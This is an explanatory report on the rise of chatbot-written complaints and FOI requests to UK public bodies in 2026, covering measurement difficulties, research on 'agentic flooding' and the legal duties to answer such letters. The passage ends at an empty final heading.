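# UK public bodies answering AI-written complaints with AI in 2026

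## What was reported in November 2026, and how complaints to UK public bodies work

People in the United Kingdom complain to public bodies about missed bin collections, parking fines, hospital care and neighbours' planned extensions. Staff must read each letter, find out what happened and write back, which public bodies call casework. Since about 2024, people have increasingly used chatbots such as ChatGPT to write these letters. The complainant types a few lines about the problem and sends the finished letter the chatbot returns. In this report, an AI-written complaint is any complaint, objection or request that a chatbot drafted in whole or in part and a person sent. Staff usually infer chatbot use from the text and cannot prove it.

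Some of the bodies that receive these letters have also started using AI to read them or help answer them. How much they use it is harder to establish than the headlines of November 2026 suggest.

### The Guardian report and the il Giornale column

On 8 November 2026 the Guardian published an article headed "'AI clog': UK public bodies battle onslaught of chatbot-generated complaints". The clog arises because a chatbot writes a complaint in seconds or minutes, while officials need far longer to check and answer it. According to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the Guardian found the problem in companies, councils, courts, schools and MPs' offices. The subjects of the complaints included adult social care, rubbish collection, parking penalties and planning applications.

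One of the main sources was Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, who takes up constituents' problems with the public bodies that caused them. In Коммерсантъ's *The Guardian* (2026), a summary in the Russian daily Kommersant, Wickens says that AI-written emails have grown from a small number in 2024 to an avalanche, and that they make up half of the office's email. Wickens added that handling cases had become harder. GMB, a trade union with members in MPs' offices, told the Guardian that AI had not reduced the workload of staff there.

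Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, an association of council lawyers, said that every sector was seeing similar problems. According to Коммерсантъ, Evans also called AI an excellent tool for getting things done quickly and noted that it can produce a complaint that sounds highly professional. Fluent legal English used to be a sign that the writer had taken advice, or at least spent an evening on the complaint, but it is now weak evidence of either. TechRadar, which covered the same story a day later, summed up the change in its headline, *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*.

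All of this is testimony from people who do the work, and one caseworker's estimate for one inbox doesn't show what is happening across the country. But local reporters have heard similar accounts elsewhere. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, described a "wave" of such messages at Newport City Council in Wales.

The Guardian reported less about the replies. Wiltshire Council, which runs local services for most of a largely rural county in south-west England, was considering whether to use AI to summarise long emails and draft first responses. People in the field also expected that public bodies might need AI to sift AI-written complaints, with humans still checking the facts and making the final decision. 凤凰网 attributes the point about human checks to people in the field, not to Wiltshire, so it is an opinion about how such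 a system should run and not a description of safeguards the council had already built.

Two days later, il Giornale published *In Gran Bretagna i cittadini combattono la burocrazia con l'AI* (2026), a satirical column by Massimiliano Parente that draws on the Guardian's article. The full headline translates as "In Great Britain citizens fight bureaucracy with AI, which now answers with AI". Someone who read only the headline would think British officials were already answering complaints with AI. In the column itself, Parente writes that public offices "are thinking of" having AI summarise the AI-written complaints, and perhaps write the replies.

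Parente's humorous column argues that an official has to check a court ruling cited in a complaint even if a chatbot made it up, and so loses the time that the citizen never spent looking for it. Some of the rulings are real but Canadian, so they are little help against an English parking fine. Once the office's AI has replied, the citizen can ask a chatbot to contest the reply, and Parente jokes that the two programs may as well argue with each other while everyone parks where they like. Casework managers' term for this problem is the repeat contact rate, meaning the share of replies that lead the complainant to write again about the same matter. If AI replies raise that rate, an office can answer each letter faster and still have more letters to answer.

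### In use, piloted or considered

The trade news site LocalGov described Wiltshire Council's use of AI in complaint handling as both a plan and an existing practice. It covered the council's annual complaints report five weeks before the Guardian's article. Eichler (2026), in *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge*, reported that the council had received 783 formal complaints in 2025-26, up 27% in a year, and was "exploring" AI tools in response. In the same article, the council said it was already using AI to help with administration so that officers could concentrate on investigating and resolving complaints. It planned to write guidance on responsible use during 2026-27 and promised that human judgement would remain central. Two days later, Eichler (2026), in *Wiltshire Council on rising complaints and the use of AI*, introduced a video interview with Perry Holmes, the council's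 director for legal and governance. According to the introduction, Holmes explains how the council "is itself using AI in complaint handling".

Wiltshire was probably already using AI on complaints in the autumn of 2026 while still considering further uses. "Administration" could cover anything from logging a letter to typing up meeting notes, and a council can use AI for all of that while it debates whether to let the software draft an answer. If the council had gone further by October than its annual report indicated, then "considering" in the November coverage understated the position. The software also arrived before the guidance on how to use it.

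It therefore helps to grade each claim about adoption, and to attach the grade to a particular task at a particular body.

- In use: staff apply the tool to real correspondence as part of their ordinary work.
- Piloted: a body tries the tool for a limited period, or in one team, in order to decide whether to keep it.
- Considered: a body has announced that it is exploring the idea, or someone there has told a reporter so, and nothing more is established.

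On this scale, Wiltshire Council was using AI for complaints administration and considering it for summarising long emails and writing first drafts, so no single label fits the whole council.

The tasks come in a rough order. Triage sorts incoming letters by type, urgency and responsible team before anyone investigates. A summary then gives the caseworker the substance of a long letter. Drafting comes last, by which point somebody should have established the facts. Human review can happen at any of these stages. It means that a member of staff with the time and authority to change the tool's output checks it before anyone relies on it.

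It is hard to tell whether public bodies use general-purpose AI assistants to answer complaints. Stein (2026) reported in *Hi, how can I help?* that Lewisham council in south-east London had rolled out Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to its staff without a published AI policy. An officer with Copilot can paste in a complaint and ask for a reply, but the rollout alone is not evidence that anyone does so.

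### The routes a grievance can take

How an AI-drafted reply could help or harm a complainant depends on where they sent the complaint. The main routes differ in who answers, what the answer can change and where a dissatisfied person can go next. The description below mostly covers England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own ombudsmen, and Scotland also has its own freedom of information law.

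When a council has missed a resident's bins for a month, the resident's first message asking for a collection is normally a service request, not yet a complaint. Wiltshire's complaints team dealt with 2,384 such requests in 2025-26, about three for every formal complaint. If the bins stay full, the resident can complain formally, and most councils then offer two stages. In the first, someone in or near the service investigates and replies. A resident who disputes the reply can ask for the second, in which a more senior officer or a central team reviews the complaint and how colleagues handled it. National Health Service hospitals generally have a single stage, in which the hospital's own organisation investigates and responds in writing.

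A complainant can then go to an ombudsman, an independent body that examines complaints once the public body's own procedure has ended. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman covers English councils and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman covers the NHS in England, but neither is an appeal court. *Wiltshire Council (25 026 258)* (2026), a decision by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, explains that the ombudsman looks for maladministration and service failure, which it calls "fault", and must also consider whether any fault did harm. The complainant, Mr X, objected to his treatment around a parish council meeting and wanted the meeting held again. Wiltshire had decided not to investigate, and the ombudsman closed the case after initial enquiries because it was unlikely to find fault in how Wiltshire had handled the matter.

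The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman tends to uphold the complaints that get past this first filter. Its annual figures in *Wiltshire Council* show that it investigated 23 complaints and upheld 19 of them (83%), compared with an average of 85% for similar authorities. These percentages cover a small, heavily filtered group, so they don't mean that four in five complaints to a council are justified. They do give a council a reason to get its first reply right, since an outside investigator may later examine any error in it, whether a person or a program made it.

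Requests for information follow a separate route from complaints. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for information it holds on record (an FOI request), and the body normally has 20 working days to respond. Someone who is refused, or who receives only part of what they wanted, can ask the same body to review its decision. They can then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, which has also published advice on checking a chatbot's draft before sending it. After that, they can appeal to a tribunal. People sometimes confuse the two routes. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Wiltshire Council (25 016 431)* (2025), Mrs Y complained that the council had accused her of rudeness to a councillor and would not share its evidence. Because she wanted to see that evidence, the ombudsman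 declined to investigate and directed her to the Information Commissioner.

An MP who receives a letter of complaint cannot overturn a council's or hospital's decision, but the MP's caseworker can write to the body concerned and press for an explanation. Each complaint handled this way creates work for both the MP's office and the body that has to answer the MP.

Parking and planning have their own procedures. A driver in England or Wales who disputes a council's penalty charge first challenges it with the council and, if the council rejects the formal challenge, can appeal to an independent adjudicator. The outcome depends on whether the driver has a valid ground, such as a missing sign, so adding a page on human rights doesn't help. A planning objector, by contrast, is commenting on somebody else's application. Planning officers consider only the points relevant to planning, such as traffic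 or loss of light. The objector may never receive a personal reply and can't appeal if the council grants permission. The interesting use of AI here is to summarise objections for the people who decide. If a summary omits the only sound point in a long objection, the objector may never find out.

A person can take several routes at once. The resident with the full bins can complain, send an FOI request for the collection records and write to their MP, who will then write to the same council.

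### Why chatbots write long, legal-sounding letters

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes a letter by repeatedly making a prediction and adding the result to the text. The training text includes complaints, statutes, judgments and solicitors' letters, so the model can reproduce the usual features of a legal complaint: numbered grounds, a citation of an Act and section, a deadline for a response and a threat of further action. A user who asks for a strong complaint about a parking fine will get most of these, even without knowing to ask for them.

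The same process explains the mistakes. References to court cases follow a regular pattern of names, year and court, and a model can complete the pattern even if the case never existed. A false statement that an LLM presents as fact is called a hallucination. Chatbots that search the web make fewer of these errors because they can look cases up, but they still make some. Models also learn from the law of many countries, so foreign law can appear in the text unless the user or the software limits it to the right country. That would explain Parente's Canadian rulings and the references to "Federal Criminals" that, according to Stein, have appeared in letters to Lewisham.

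People writing by hand stop when they have made their main point or run out of time. A chatbot produces the tenth paragraph as readily as the first, and the sender need not even read it. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for writing to politicians and making FOI requests, explains the consequence in terms of friction, meaning the effort, time or money needed to submit something. mySociety argues that friction had limited the number of planning objections, letters to representatives and FOI requests, because many people who might have written found the process too slow or thought it needed expertise. No one designed that limit as a policy, but public bodies hired staff to handle the volume of letters they received under it.

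The limit was also never fair, because it held back people with good claims who write badly as well as people with weak claims. Local Government Lawyer lists those who struggle with formal correspondence among the people AI can help most. An office that treats every chatbot-written letter as a nuisance will therefore turn away some complainants whom the old system failed.

Researchers use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI and strains the service. Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan collected 84 cases from 11 countries, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. They included a case if the public body itself, or a credible observer, attributed the surge to the public's use of AI, and these attributions can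 be wrong. The word "agentic" also slightly overstates the British evidence. It refers to programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, whereas the letters in the Guardian's report came from people who asked a chatbot for a draft and sent it themselves.

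## How much incoming correspondence is written with AI

No one has measured what share of the letters reaching UK public bodies are written with a chatbot. For *Generative complaints*, the journalist Martin Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures for new cases from a dozen ombudsmen and similar bodies. The broad trend was upward, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it. Staff can tell that the letters have changed, but they can only guess how many were written with AI. Counts of letters are more reliable than these guesses, but they don't separate the letters written with AI from the rest.

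### What staff have noticed

The best-known estimate is Hollie Wickens's, that half of one Labour MP's incoming email is AI-written. The claim has become stronger as others have repeated it. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026) states that about half the emails "involve some form of AI", which would include a letter that a constituent wrote and had a chatbot spell-check. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a news brief of about sixty words, describes the same emails as "written by artificial intelligence". The difference matters for workload because a letter that AI has only tidied up may be easier to answer than the original.

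The GMB union told the Guardian that caseloads in some MPs' offices had doubled or more, according to 凤凰网. But about half of current MPs were first elected in the July 2024 general election, and a new MP's office starts with few cases and gets more as constituents learn it exists. Some caseloads would therefore have grown a great deal by 2026 even without chatbots.

The main evidence on the length of complaints comes from council lawyers. BriefTea reports them saying that complaints that once ran to two pages are often ten times longer, and that some reach 200 pages. 凤凰网 reports that "most" complaints have grown tenfold and that the longest known is 200 pages. Neither account is based on page counts from a sample of complaints. Lawyers also see an unusual selection, since a complaint tends to reach them when the writer threatens legal action, and they probably never see a two-page letter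 about a missed bin collection.

Councils have given similar accounts without figures. In July 2026 Lewisham officers told councillors that residents' use of AI had brought more enquiries, and more detailed ones, with multiple references to legislation and statutory duties. Stein reports that around 500 officers there handle complaints and enquiries, so no single officer sees enough of the correspondence to judge the total. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) describes an annual report in which Rhondda Cynon Taf Council, in south Wales, noted an increase in the "likely" use of AI in complaints about adult and children's services. Thomas reported that the "wave" at Newport City Council was "only growing", again without figures.

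Officials often hedge when they speak on the record. *Drowning in AI tide*, an article by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ, quotes the Local Government Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, on a rise in "complaints that may well have made use of AI". Accounts also differ on when the change happened. Wickens remembers a trickle in 2024, while Deborah Evans of Lawyers in Local Government told Peters that it had become noticeable only about six months before they spoke and had then "really ramped up".

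So many people in different offices describe the same features that it is hard to doubt the letters have changed, but it is less clear what share of them has.

### Why reading the letters doesn't give a reliable count

Staff usually judge whether a letter was written with AI by its style, but solicitors and people who copy a template from an advice charity also write long, formal letters. Staff won't suspect a letter if the sender told the chatbot to keep it short and plain. A citation of an invented court case is better evidence, but it identifies only the people who didn't check the chatbot's citations.

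These mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a caseworker recognises 70% of AI-written letters and wrongly suspects 10% of the others. If 10 letters in every 100 are AI-written, the caseworker will suspect 16, of which 9 were not written with AI. If 50 in every 100 are AI-written, the caseworker will suspect only 40. The same caseworker therefore overestimates AI use when it is low and underestimates it when it is high. These error rates are invented, and a real office doesn't know its own.

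The signs of AI writing also change. Rosenbaum observes in *Asking for more* (2026) that AI-generated FOI requests have improved, although they still tend to be verbose and to ask for similar material in several different ways. As the obvious faults disappear, the number of letters suspected of being AI-written could fall even as the use of AI rises.

Detection software has the same weakness. It scores a text by how closely its word patterns resemble a model's output, and it is less reliable on short or edited texts. It has also wrongly flagged work by people writing in their second language, who are among those who could benefit most from help with a formal letter. Offices should not treat a complaint differently because of such a score.

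Estimating the share of AI-written text across thousands of letters is more feasible than judging whether AI wrote a single letter. Researchers can compare how often particular words appeared before and after chatbots became common, and work out what mixture of human and machine text would produce the change. Rosenbaum cites a US study that found evidence of LLM text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, and knew of no British equivalent. The American figure isn't comparable with Wickens's figure of half, because it comes from another country and another kind of complaint, and it excludes uses of AI that leave no detectable text in the letter.

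### What the totals show

Central government bodies received a record 94,526 FOI requests in 2025. In *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, Markson (2026) mentioned the record numbers alongside the rise in AI use, but something other than AI use explains a large part of the total.

In February 2021 the Ministry of Defence began moving about 9.7 million historic service personnel records to the National Archives. Rosenbaum explains that the ministry had treated requests for these files as ordinary business and had not counted them as FOI requests. The National Archives does count them, so the transfer brought requests such as those for a grandfather's army record into the FOI statistics. According to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) for January to March, the transfer led to a 321% increase in requests to the National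 Archives between 2022 and 2025.

Rosenbaum uses figures from government departments because they give a cleaner series. Departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, up 21% from 38,536 in 2024, with particularly large increases at the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions. Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause. The Information Commissioner's Office says only that AI "may explain" the rise in 2025.

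The next quarter's figures fit that explanation less well. Departments received 239 more requests in January to March 2026 than a year earlier, a rise of about 2%, and requests to the Department for Work and Pensions fell by 184. Across all the central bodies in the *Freedom of Information statistics*, the total fell by 10%, almost entirely because the surge at the National Archives was subsiding. A single quarter can be misleading, but if chatbots had caused most of the 21% jump and their use was still growing, requests to departments would probably have risen by more than 2%.

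Below central government the figures are patchy. Nobody collects FOI totals for other public bodies centrally in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, and many larger authorities ignore the code of practice that tells them to publish their own. The available numbers are mostly undramatic:

- Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025-26, according to 凤凰网, which was 5% above its previous peak.
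- Telford & Wrekin Council received 1,338 in a year, up 6%, and the London borough of Merton reported a 7% rise, according to Peters.
- Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, received 98 in April to June 2026, down from 181 in the same months of 2025. The trust's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Access request Statistics* (2026) show a fall in every quarter between.

Increases of 5% to 7% are a real burden for a small team, but not an overwhelming one. An official at the London Office of Technology & Innovation told Peters that AI explained why FOI requests and requests for personal data were "increasing for every council". People can use a chatbot to write to Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, as easily as to a council, so ease of writing can't be the only influence on the numbers.

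The longest local series is in Pembrokeshire County Council's *Freedom of Information/Environmental Information Regulations* page, which lists completed requests by calendar year. The council completed 807 in 2021, 858 in 2022, 1,027 in 2023, 1,166 in 2024 and 1,253 in 2025. The total rose by more than half in four years, and most of the increase came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But growth was fastest in 2023, at 20%, and slowed to 14% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, just as staff elsewhere were starting to notice large numbers of AI-written letters. By the middle of 2026 the council had completed 588 requests, slightly under half of the 2025 total.

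Complaints have risen faster than most of these FOI figures. Formal complaints to Wiltshire Council more than doubled in the four years to 2025-26, and its service requests rose 40% in a year. Eichler also reported that complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose 33% nationally and 32% for Wiltshire. These two rates are so close that the cause is unlikely to be specific to Wiltshire. AI could explain the rise, but so could any other change affecting councils across England, such as longer waits for support or a greater readiness to complain.

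Peters treats AI's role as confirmed in one large case, an AI-driven campaign that generated at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. The case shows what an organised campaign can do, but not how many ordinary objectors use chatbots. It also undermines the habit in public administration of judging public feeling by the volume of correspondence. mySociety expects volume to become a steadily poorer signal as AI use increases.

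### The agentic flooding study

The broadest collection of evidence is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which introduced the term "agentic flooding". The search covered 12 countries, including the UK, and 13 areas of government such as courts, benefits, health and FOI. For each combination of country and area, an LLM with web access suggested services where AI might be driving a surge, which produced 2,288 candidates. Further LLM calls researched and criticised almost all of them, for up to five rounds, before a human reviewer decided which to keep.

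A case had to pass three tests:

1. There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make the service cheaper or easier to use, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this mechanism. A rising total was not enough.
3. A government source or a reputable outside one had publicly attributed the change to AI.

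Only 84 cases, fewer than one candidate in twenty, passed all the tests, and the third test eliminated the most. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the cases (69%), and the evidence for the other 26 comes from outside sources such as the press or professional journals. Schmitz and colleagues found more requests in 50 cases (60%) and longer or more complex requests in 76 (90%). Both effects appeared in 42 cases, so only eight had more requests without longer or more complex ones. The British examples include the online system for money claims and consultations on councils' local plans, which each showed both effects. The most extreme examples were in German social courts, where some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

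Schmitz and colleagues assembled these cases by looking for people who blamed AI, so the percentages don't show that AI has flooded 4% of public services or that officials blame AI for 69% of surges. They say their method can't support causal claims about AI or estimates of how common flooding is. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for volume over time, and some of the series they plot began to rise before ChatGPT existed. The 90% figure for complexity may also be too high, because officials are more likely to notice a strange twenty-page letter than a short online form that someone filled in with AI.

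The best argument offered for AI's involvement is that officials in different countries and services give the same explanation. If they were wrong, the argument goes, many of them must have made the same mistake independently. But the officials are not entirely independent. They read the same news about chatbots, and a manager who sees a growing backlog and some oddly written letters can easily attribute both to AI. The argument is much stronger for the claim that AI has made correspondence more complex than for the claim that it has increased the volume, because a letter full of invented cases is itself evidence of AI use, while a 7% rise in volume could have other causes.

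### More letters and longer letters

Complaints can grow in number or in length independently, but an office's usual statistics track only the number. Suppose a team receives 100 two-page complaints a month, or 200 pages. If the number of complaints doubled, the team would have 400 pages to read, and the increase would appear in its statistics. If each complaint grew to twenty pages instead, the team would have 2,000 pages to read with no change in the recorded number.

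Extra complaints and longer complaints add different kinds of work. Every additional complaint needs its own log entry, deadline and reply, even when it is short and clear. A longer complaint still has one deadline and one reply, but the caseworker has to find the grievance in it and decide which of the other points need an answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office describing AI-generated FOI requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands". Page counts overstate the extra work when a complaint makes the same point four times, and understate it when the only allegation that matters, such as a child being at risk, appears on page 17.

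The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Schmitz and colleagues note that capping the number of requests per person does not limit the length of each request.

Longer correspondence may also explain some of the conflicting evidence. If chatbots have so far mainly made correspondence longer, caseworkers could be right that their jobs have become much harder, even where the number of items received has risen by only 5% or 6%.

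### Other reasons for the increase

The Housing Ombudsman, which handles residents' complaints about social housing in England, received about 2,600 complaints in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025. Chatbots spread over the same years and may have contributed to the rise, but access to the ombudsman also became easier. Until October 2022, tenants who had finished their landlord's complaints procedure had to wait eight weeks before going to the ombudsman, unless an MP, a councillor or a tenant panel referred the case. Parliament removed that requirement. Since April 2024, landlords have also had a legal duty to follow the ombudsman's complaint-handling code, which requires them to tell tenants that the ombudsman exists. Both changes would have raised the total even without AI, so the annual figures don't show how much of the increase, if any, is due to chatbots.

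Administrative problems can also cause a surge in complaints. In Rosenbaum's data, complaints to the Pensions Ombudsman fell sharply and then spiked in mid-2023, because its online form was unavailable for a time and people rushed to complain when it returned. Someone who saw only the chart might have attributed the spike to ChatGPT, which was then in its first year.

AI may still have contributed to the rise. Chatbots make complaining easier and offer to draft the letter, so Rosenbaum would be surprised if they had no effect on the number of complaints. That is a good reason to expect some increase, but a council can't use it to work out whether AI accounts for a tenth of its extra complaints or most of them.

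### What a sound measurement would need

An office could look for signs of AI use in letters it already holds by drawing a random sample from each year, starting before November 2022. For each letter, it could record the length, the number of separate issues and the number of legal references, and how many of those references are real and relevant. It would not have to guess whether AI wrote the letter. If length and false references jumped after 2022 in a service whose rules had stayed the same, AI would be the most likely explanation.

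The *Freedom of Information statistics* for early 2026 cover 20,592 requests, of which 2,010 were too unclear to answer without clarification. Tracking that share over several years would show whether requests are becoming harder to understand.

To estimate how many people use chatbots, the office would have to ask them. A voluntary question on the complaint form could separate "AI wrote the letter" from "AI corrected my draft", provided that the caseworker never saw the answer. Some people would not admit to using AI, so the result would probably understate its use. If about half of 200 randomly chosen replies reported AI use, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, before allowing for untruthful answers. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest surveys and usage data from AI companies, and cite an analysis that classed about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as help with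 government.

It is harder to work out how much of the increase AI has caused. One option is to compare services that accept letters of any length with services that use short fixed forms, since drafting help should matter more for the first kind. The office would also need to count people separately from letters, so that one resident who writes six times isn't counted as six dissatisfied residents. mySociety recommends tracking what people ask for and which part of the system they ask, as well as the overall level of demand. A council could then see whether its extra complaints came from chatbot use or from a service problem such as missed bin collections.

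## When an AI-written complaint must be answered

A public body's duty to answer a letter depends on what the letter asks for and which route it belongs to. AI authorship does not cancel that duty on any of the main routes, so staff don't need to work out whether a chatbot wrote the letter, which they can't do reliably. They also can't clear a backlog by setting aside everything that looks machine-written.

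The strength of the duty to reply varies. People who send FOI requests have a legal right to a response. Social landlords must follow a statutory code on complaints, while the equivalent code for English councils is formally only guidance. A planning objector may get no personal reply. No law requires MPs to answer constituents, so their offices could ignore AI-written emails, though few MPs would risk it.

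### FOI requests

The Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on AI and freedom of information (FOI) requests on 6 May 2026. Deborah Clark, a manager at the regulator, said in the announcement, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), that the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements". Officers therefore apply the existing tests in the Freedom of Information Act.

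A valid request under section 8 of the Act must be in writing, give the requester's name and an address for correspondence (an email address will do), and describe the information wanted. A request that a chatbot generated from a single prompt is valid if it meets these conditions, even if it contains mistakes about the law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) compares it to a request sent through social media, which nobody had in mind when the Act came into force in 2005. Automated requests are most likely to fail on the name, which must be the requester's real one. The ICO refers bodies to its section 8 guidance if they suspect that someone is using AI to write under pseudonyms, or that a bot is sending requests with no human involved.

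A request can be valid even if the officer can't tell what information the person wants. In that case, the officer should ask promptly, and the 20 working days start only when the clarification arrives. The body can hold off answering only if it reasonably needs more detail to identify and find the information, so it can't ask for clarification just to make people shorten their letters.

Section 12 lets a body refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. For councils and most other bodies outside central government, the limit is £450, or 18 hours of staff time at the fixed rate of £25 an hour. The limit covers only the time needed to establish whether the body holds the information and to locate, retrieve and extract it. Time spent reading the request does not count, so a body can't use section 12 to refuse a twenty-page letter that asks for one easily found document.

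The First-tier Tribunal's *Peter Swain v The Information Commissioner* (2026) shows how the limit applies to a long request. Swain sent the Health and Safety Executive a request with sixteen items. Some asked for explanations or posed hypothetical questions, although the Act covers only recorded information, and one asked for Swain's own personal data, which falls under data protection law. Staff would have had to go through 2,036 case files by hand to answer just two of the items. The Executive estimated that this would take 716.6 hours, 40 times the limit, at about 21 minutes a file. The judgment does not mention AI, but the request resembles those that FOI officers now attribute to chatbots.

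A body that refuses a request because of its cost must also help the person to ask for something it can provide, because section 16 requires reasonable advice and assistance. The tribunal found that the Executive had not met this duty, although the refusal stood.

Section 14 covers vexatious and repeated requests. The Information Commissioner's Office suggests that bodies consider it in five situations, and adds that there may be others:

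- The request would place an excessive burden on the body, but section 12 does not cover the cost.
- The same person keeps using AI to ask for much the same information.
- Someone uses AI to produce requests whose sole aim is to hamper the body or use up its resources.
- The requests pursue matters that the body has already told the requester it considers closed.
- A group is using AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign.

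Officers should be careful about refusing a request as vexatious. The Health and Safety Executive originally refused Swain's request on that ground, and the Information Commissioner agreed. The tribunal ruled that both had chosen the wrong section. It held that burden alone will rarely make a request vexatious, particularly without evidence of a bad motive, harassment or misuse of the process. A chatbot adds to the burden and may make the tone hostile, but neither is good evidence of the sender's motive.

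Two other rulings from 2026 show how hard it is to predict which requests will be ruled vexatious. Solicitors Journal's *Sanders v Information Commissioner* describes a decision in March that the Financial Ombudsman Service could refuse 32 requests as vexatious, in a dispute that had produced 800 to 900 emails. In May, in *Martin Baker v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal allowed Baker's appeal and ordered the London borough of Richmond upon Thames to release information. The council had counted 22 requests and 120 follow-up emails from Baker, most of them about the health suite at a leisure centre. First-tier Tribunal decisions don't bind later tribunals, so a public body can't adopt a number of emails as its threshold.

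A body that refuses a request must also reply, telling the requester within the 20 working days that it is relying on section 12 or section 14. Richmond first called Baker's requests vexatious when the Commissioner was already investigating. The Commissioner found the council in breach for raising this so late, even though he agreed at the time that the requests were vexatious.

### Ordinary complaints

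The Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* requires social landlords to accept a complaint unless they have a valid reason not to and can show evidence for it. It gives three examples of acceptable exclusions: the problem arose more than 12 months ago, court proceedings have started, or the landlord has already considered the matter as a complaint. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* uses nearly the same words for councils, with "should" in place of "must". Even so, that ombudsman can find maladministration if a council departs from the code without sufficient explanation.

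Under both codes, an organisation must consider each complaint on its merits and avoid blanket exclusions. If it refuses a complaint, the person who made it can complain to the ombudsman about the refusal. A council that announced it would no longer accept AI-written complaints would therefore risk a finding against it.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guide for complaint managers* gives councils a longer list of exclusions, which doesn't include a complaint's length or the use of AI to write it. The list isn't exhaustive, so a council could try to add them, but it would have to show that the new exclusion was reasonable and did not deny people redress. Some of the listed exclusions do cover parts of a typical chatbot letter. A council can normally decline to treat an objection to its general policies or spending as a complaint, and it can send a driver who disputes a parking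 penalty to the statutory appeal. A threat to sue, even in a formal letter before action, doesn't exclude a complaint, because the exclusion for legal action applies only once someone has applied to a court.

The NHS has its own complaints regulations. At least one trust, Stockport NHS Foundation Trust, promises in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write a complaint* that it will not turn away a complaint or handle it differently because AI helped write it. A complaint also cannot be rejected just because it is complex.

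Councils have made similar promises but differ on who should shorten a long complaint. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* commits the council to treating all complaints equally and contacting the sender if anything is unclear. North Tyneside Council may summarise a long or repetitive complaint itself and investigate the main points, which saves the resident trouble but risks leaving out something important. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns that the council may ask for a shorter, clearer version "before we can begin".

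Barnet's approach is the hardest to reconcile with the codes. A resident who used a chatbot because of a disability or poor English may be unable to write the shorter version. Barnet also warns that AI-assisted complaints may take longer than its published timetable. The codes give landlords and councils five working days to acknowledge, define and log a complaint. They allow extensions for complex complaints, but a short, clear complaint should not wait longer because the resident admitted using ChatGPT. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins thinks that word limits and declarations of AI use may be lawful if a body applies them consistently and first assesses their effect on people who rely on AI to communicate.

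The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable actions by complainants* gives examples of unreasonable behaviour that a chatbot makes easy: sending detailed letters every few days, resubmitting a complaint with minor variations, and raising many unimportant questions while insisting on an answer to each. These all describe how a person behaves over time, so one very long letter doesn't qualify. Refusing to specify the grounds of a complaint is unreasonable only "despite offers of help", so an office that may need to rely on the policy later should offer that help early and keep a record of it.

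Even when a restriction on contact is justified, staff still have to read the person's letters. A council can decide to file them without replying, but the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman expects someone to check each one for significant new information or a safeguarding concern. If someone carries on after the council has restricted contact, Coventry City Council's *Managing unreasonable complainant contact* lets a senior manager stop the investigation as a last resort and refer the person to the ombudsman.

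### Agreeing what the complaint is about

The codes offer a better way to handle long complaints than refusing them. When a social landlord logs a complaint, it must write a "complaint definition" setting out its understanding of the problem and the outcome the resident wants, and it must ask about anything unclear. Its reply must address every point in the definition, which may have far fewer points than the letter. A good definition can reduce twenty pages to three sentences, and the resident sees it early enough to object if something is missing.

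*Case Study*, from the private healthcare complaints adjudicator ISCAS, describes a complaint that stalled at this step. The provider agreed to a patient's request to take a complaint to the second stage, then asked the patient to confirm the "heads of complaint", a list of the specific issues for investigation. The patient felt that the list left out some points and refused to confirm it. The patient was also using AI to draft letters, and these added complex legal language, procedural arguments unrelated to the original complaint and many new points for the provider to answer. The two sides never agreed on the heads, so nobody investigated the care the patient had complained about.

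The AI may not have been the main cause of the deadlock, although ISCAS presents the case as a lesson about AI. The patient was already unhappy with the list, and ISCAS does not say whether the missing points belonged on it. The procedure also made the deadlock possible, because the investigation could not start until the patient confirmed the heads of complaint. Under the housing code, a landlord has to set out its understanding of the complaint but does not need the resident's signature. It can investigate the issues both sides accept and record the disagreement about the rest.

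### The cost of checking false law

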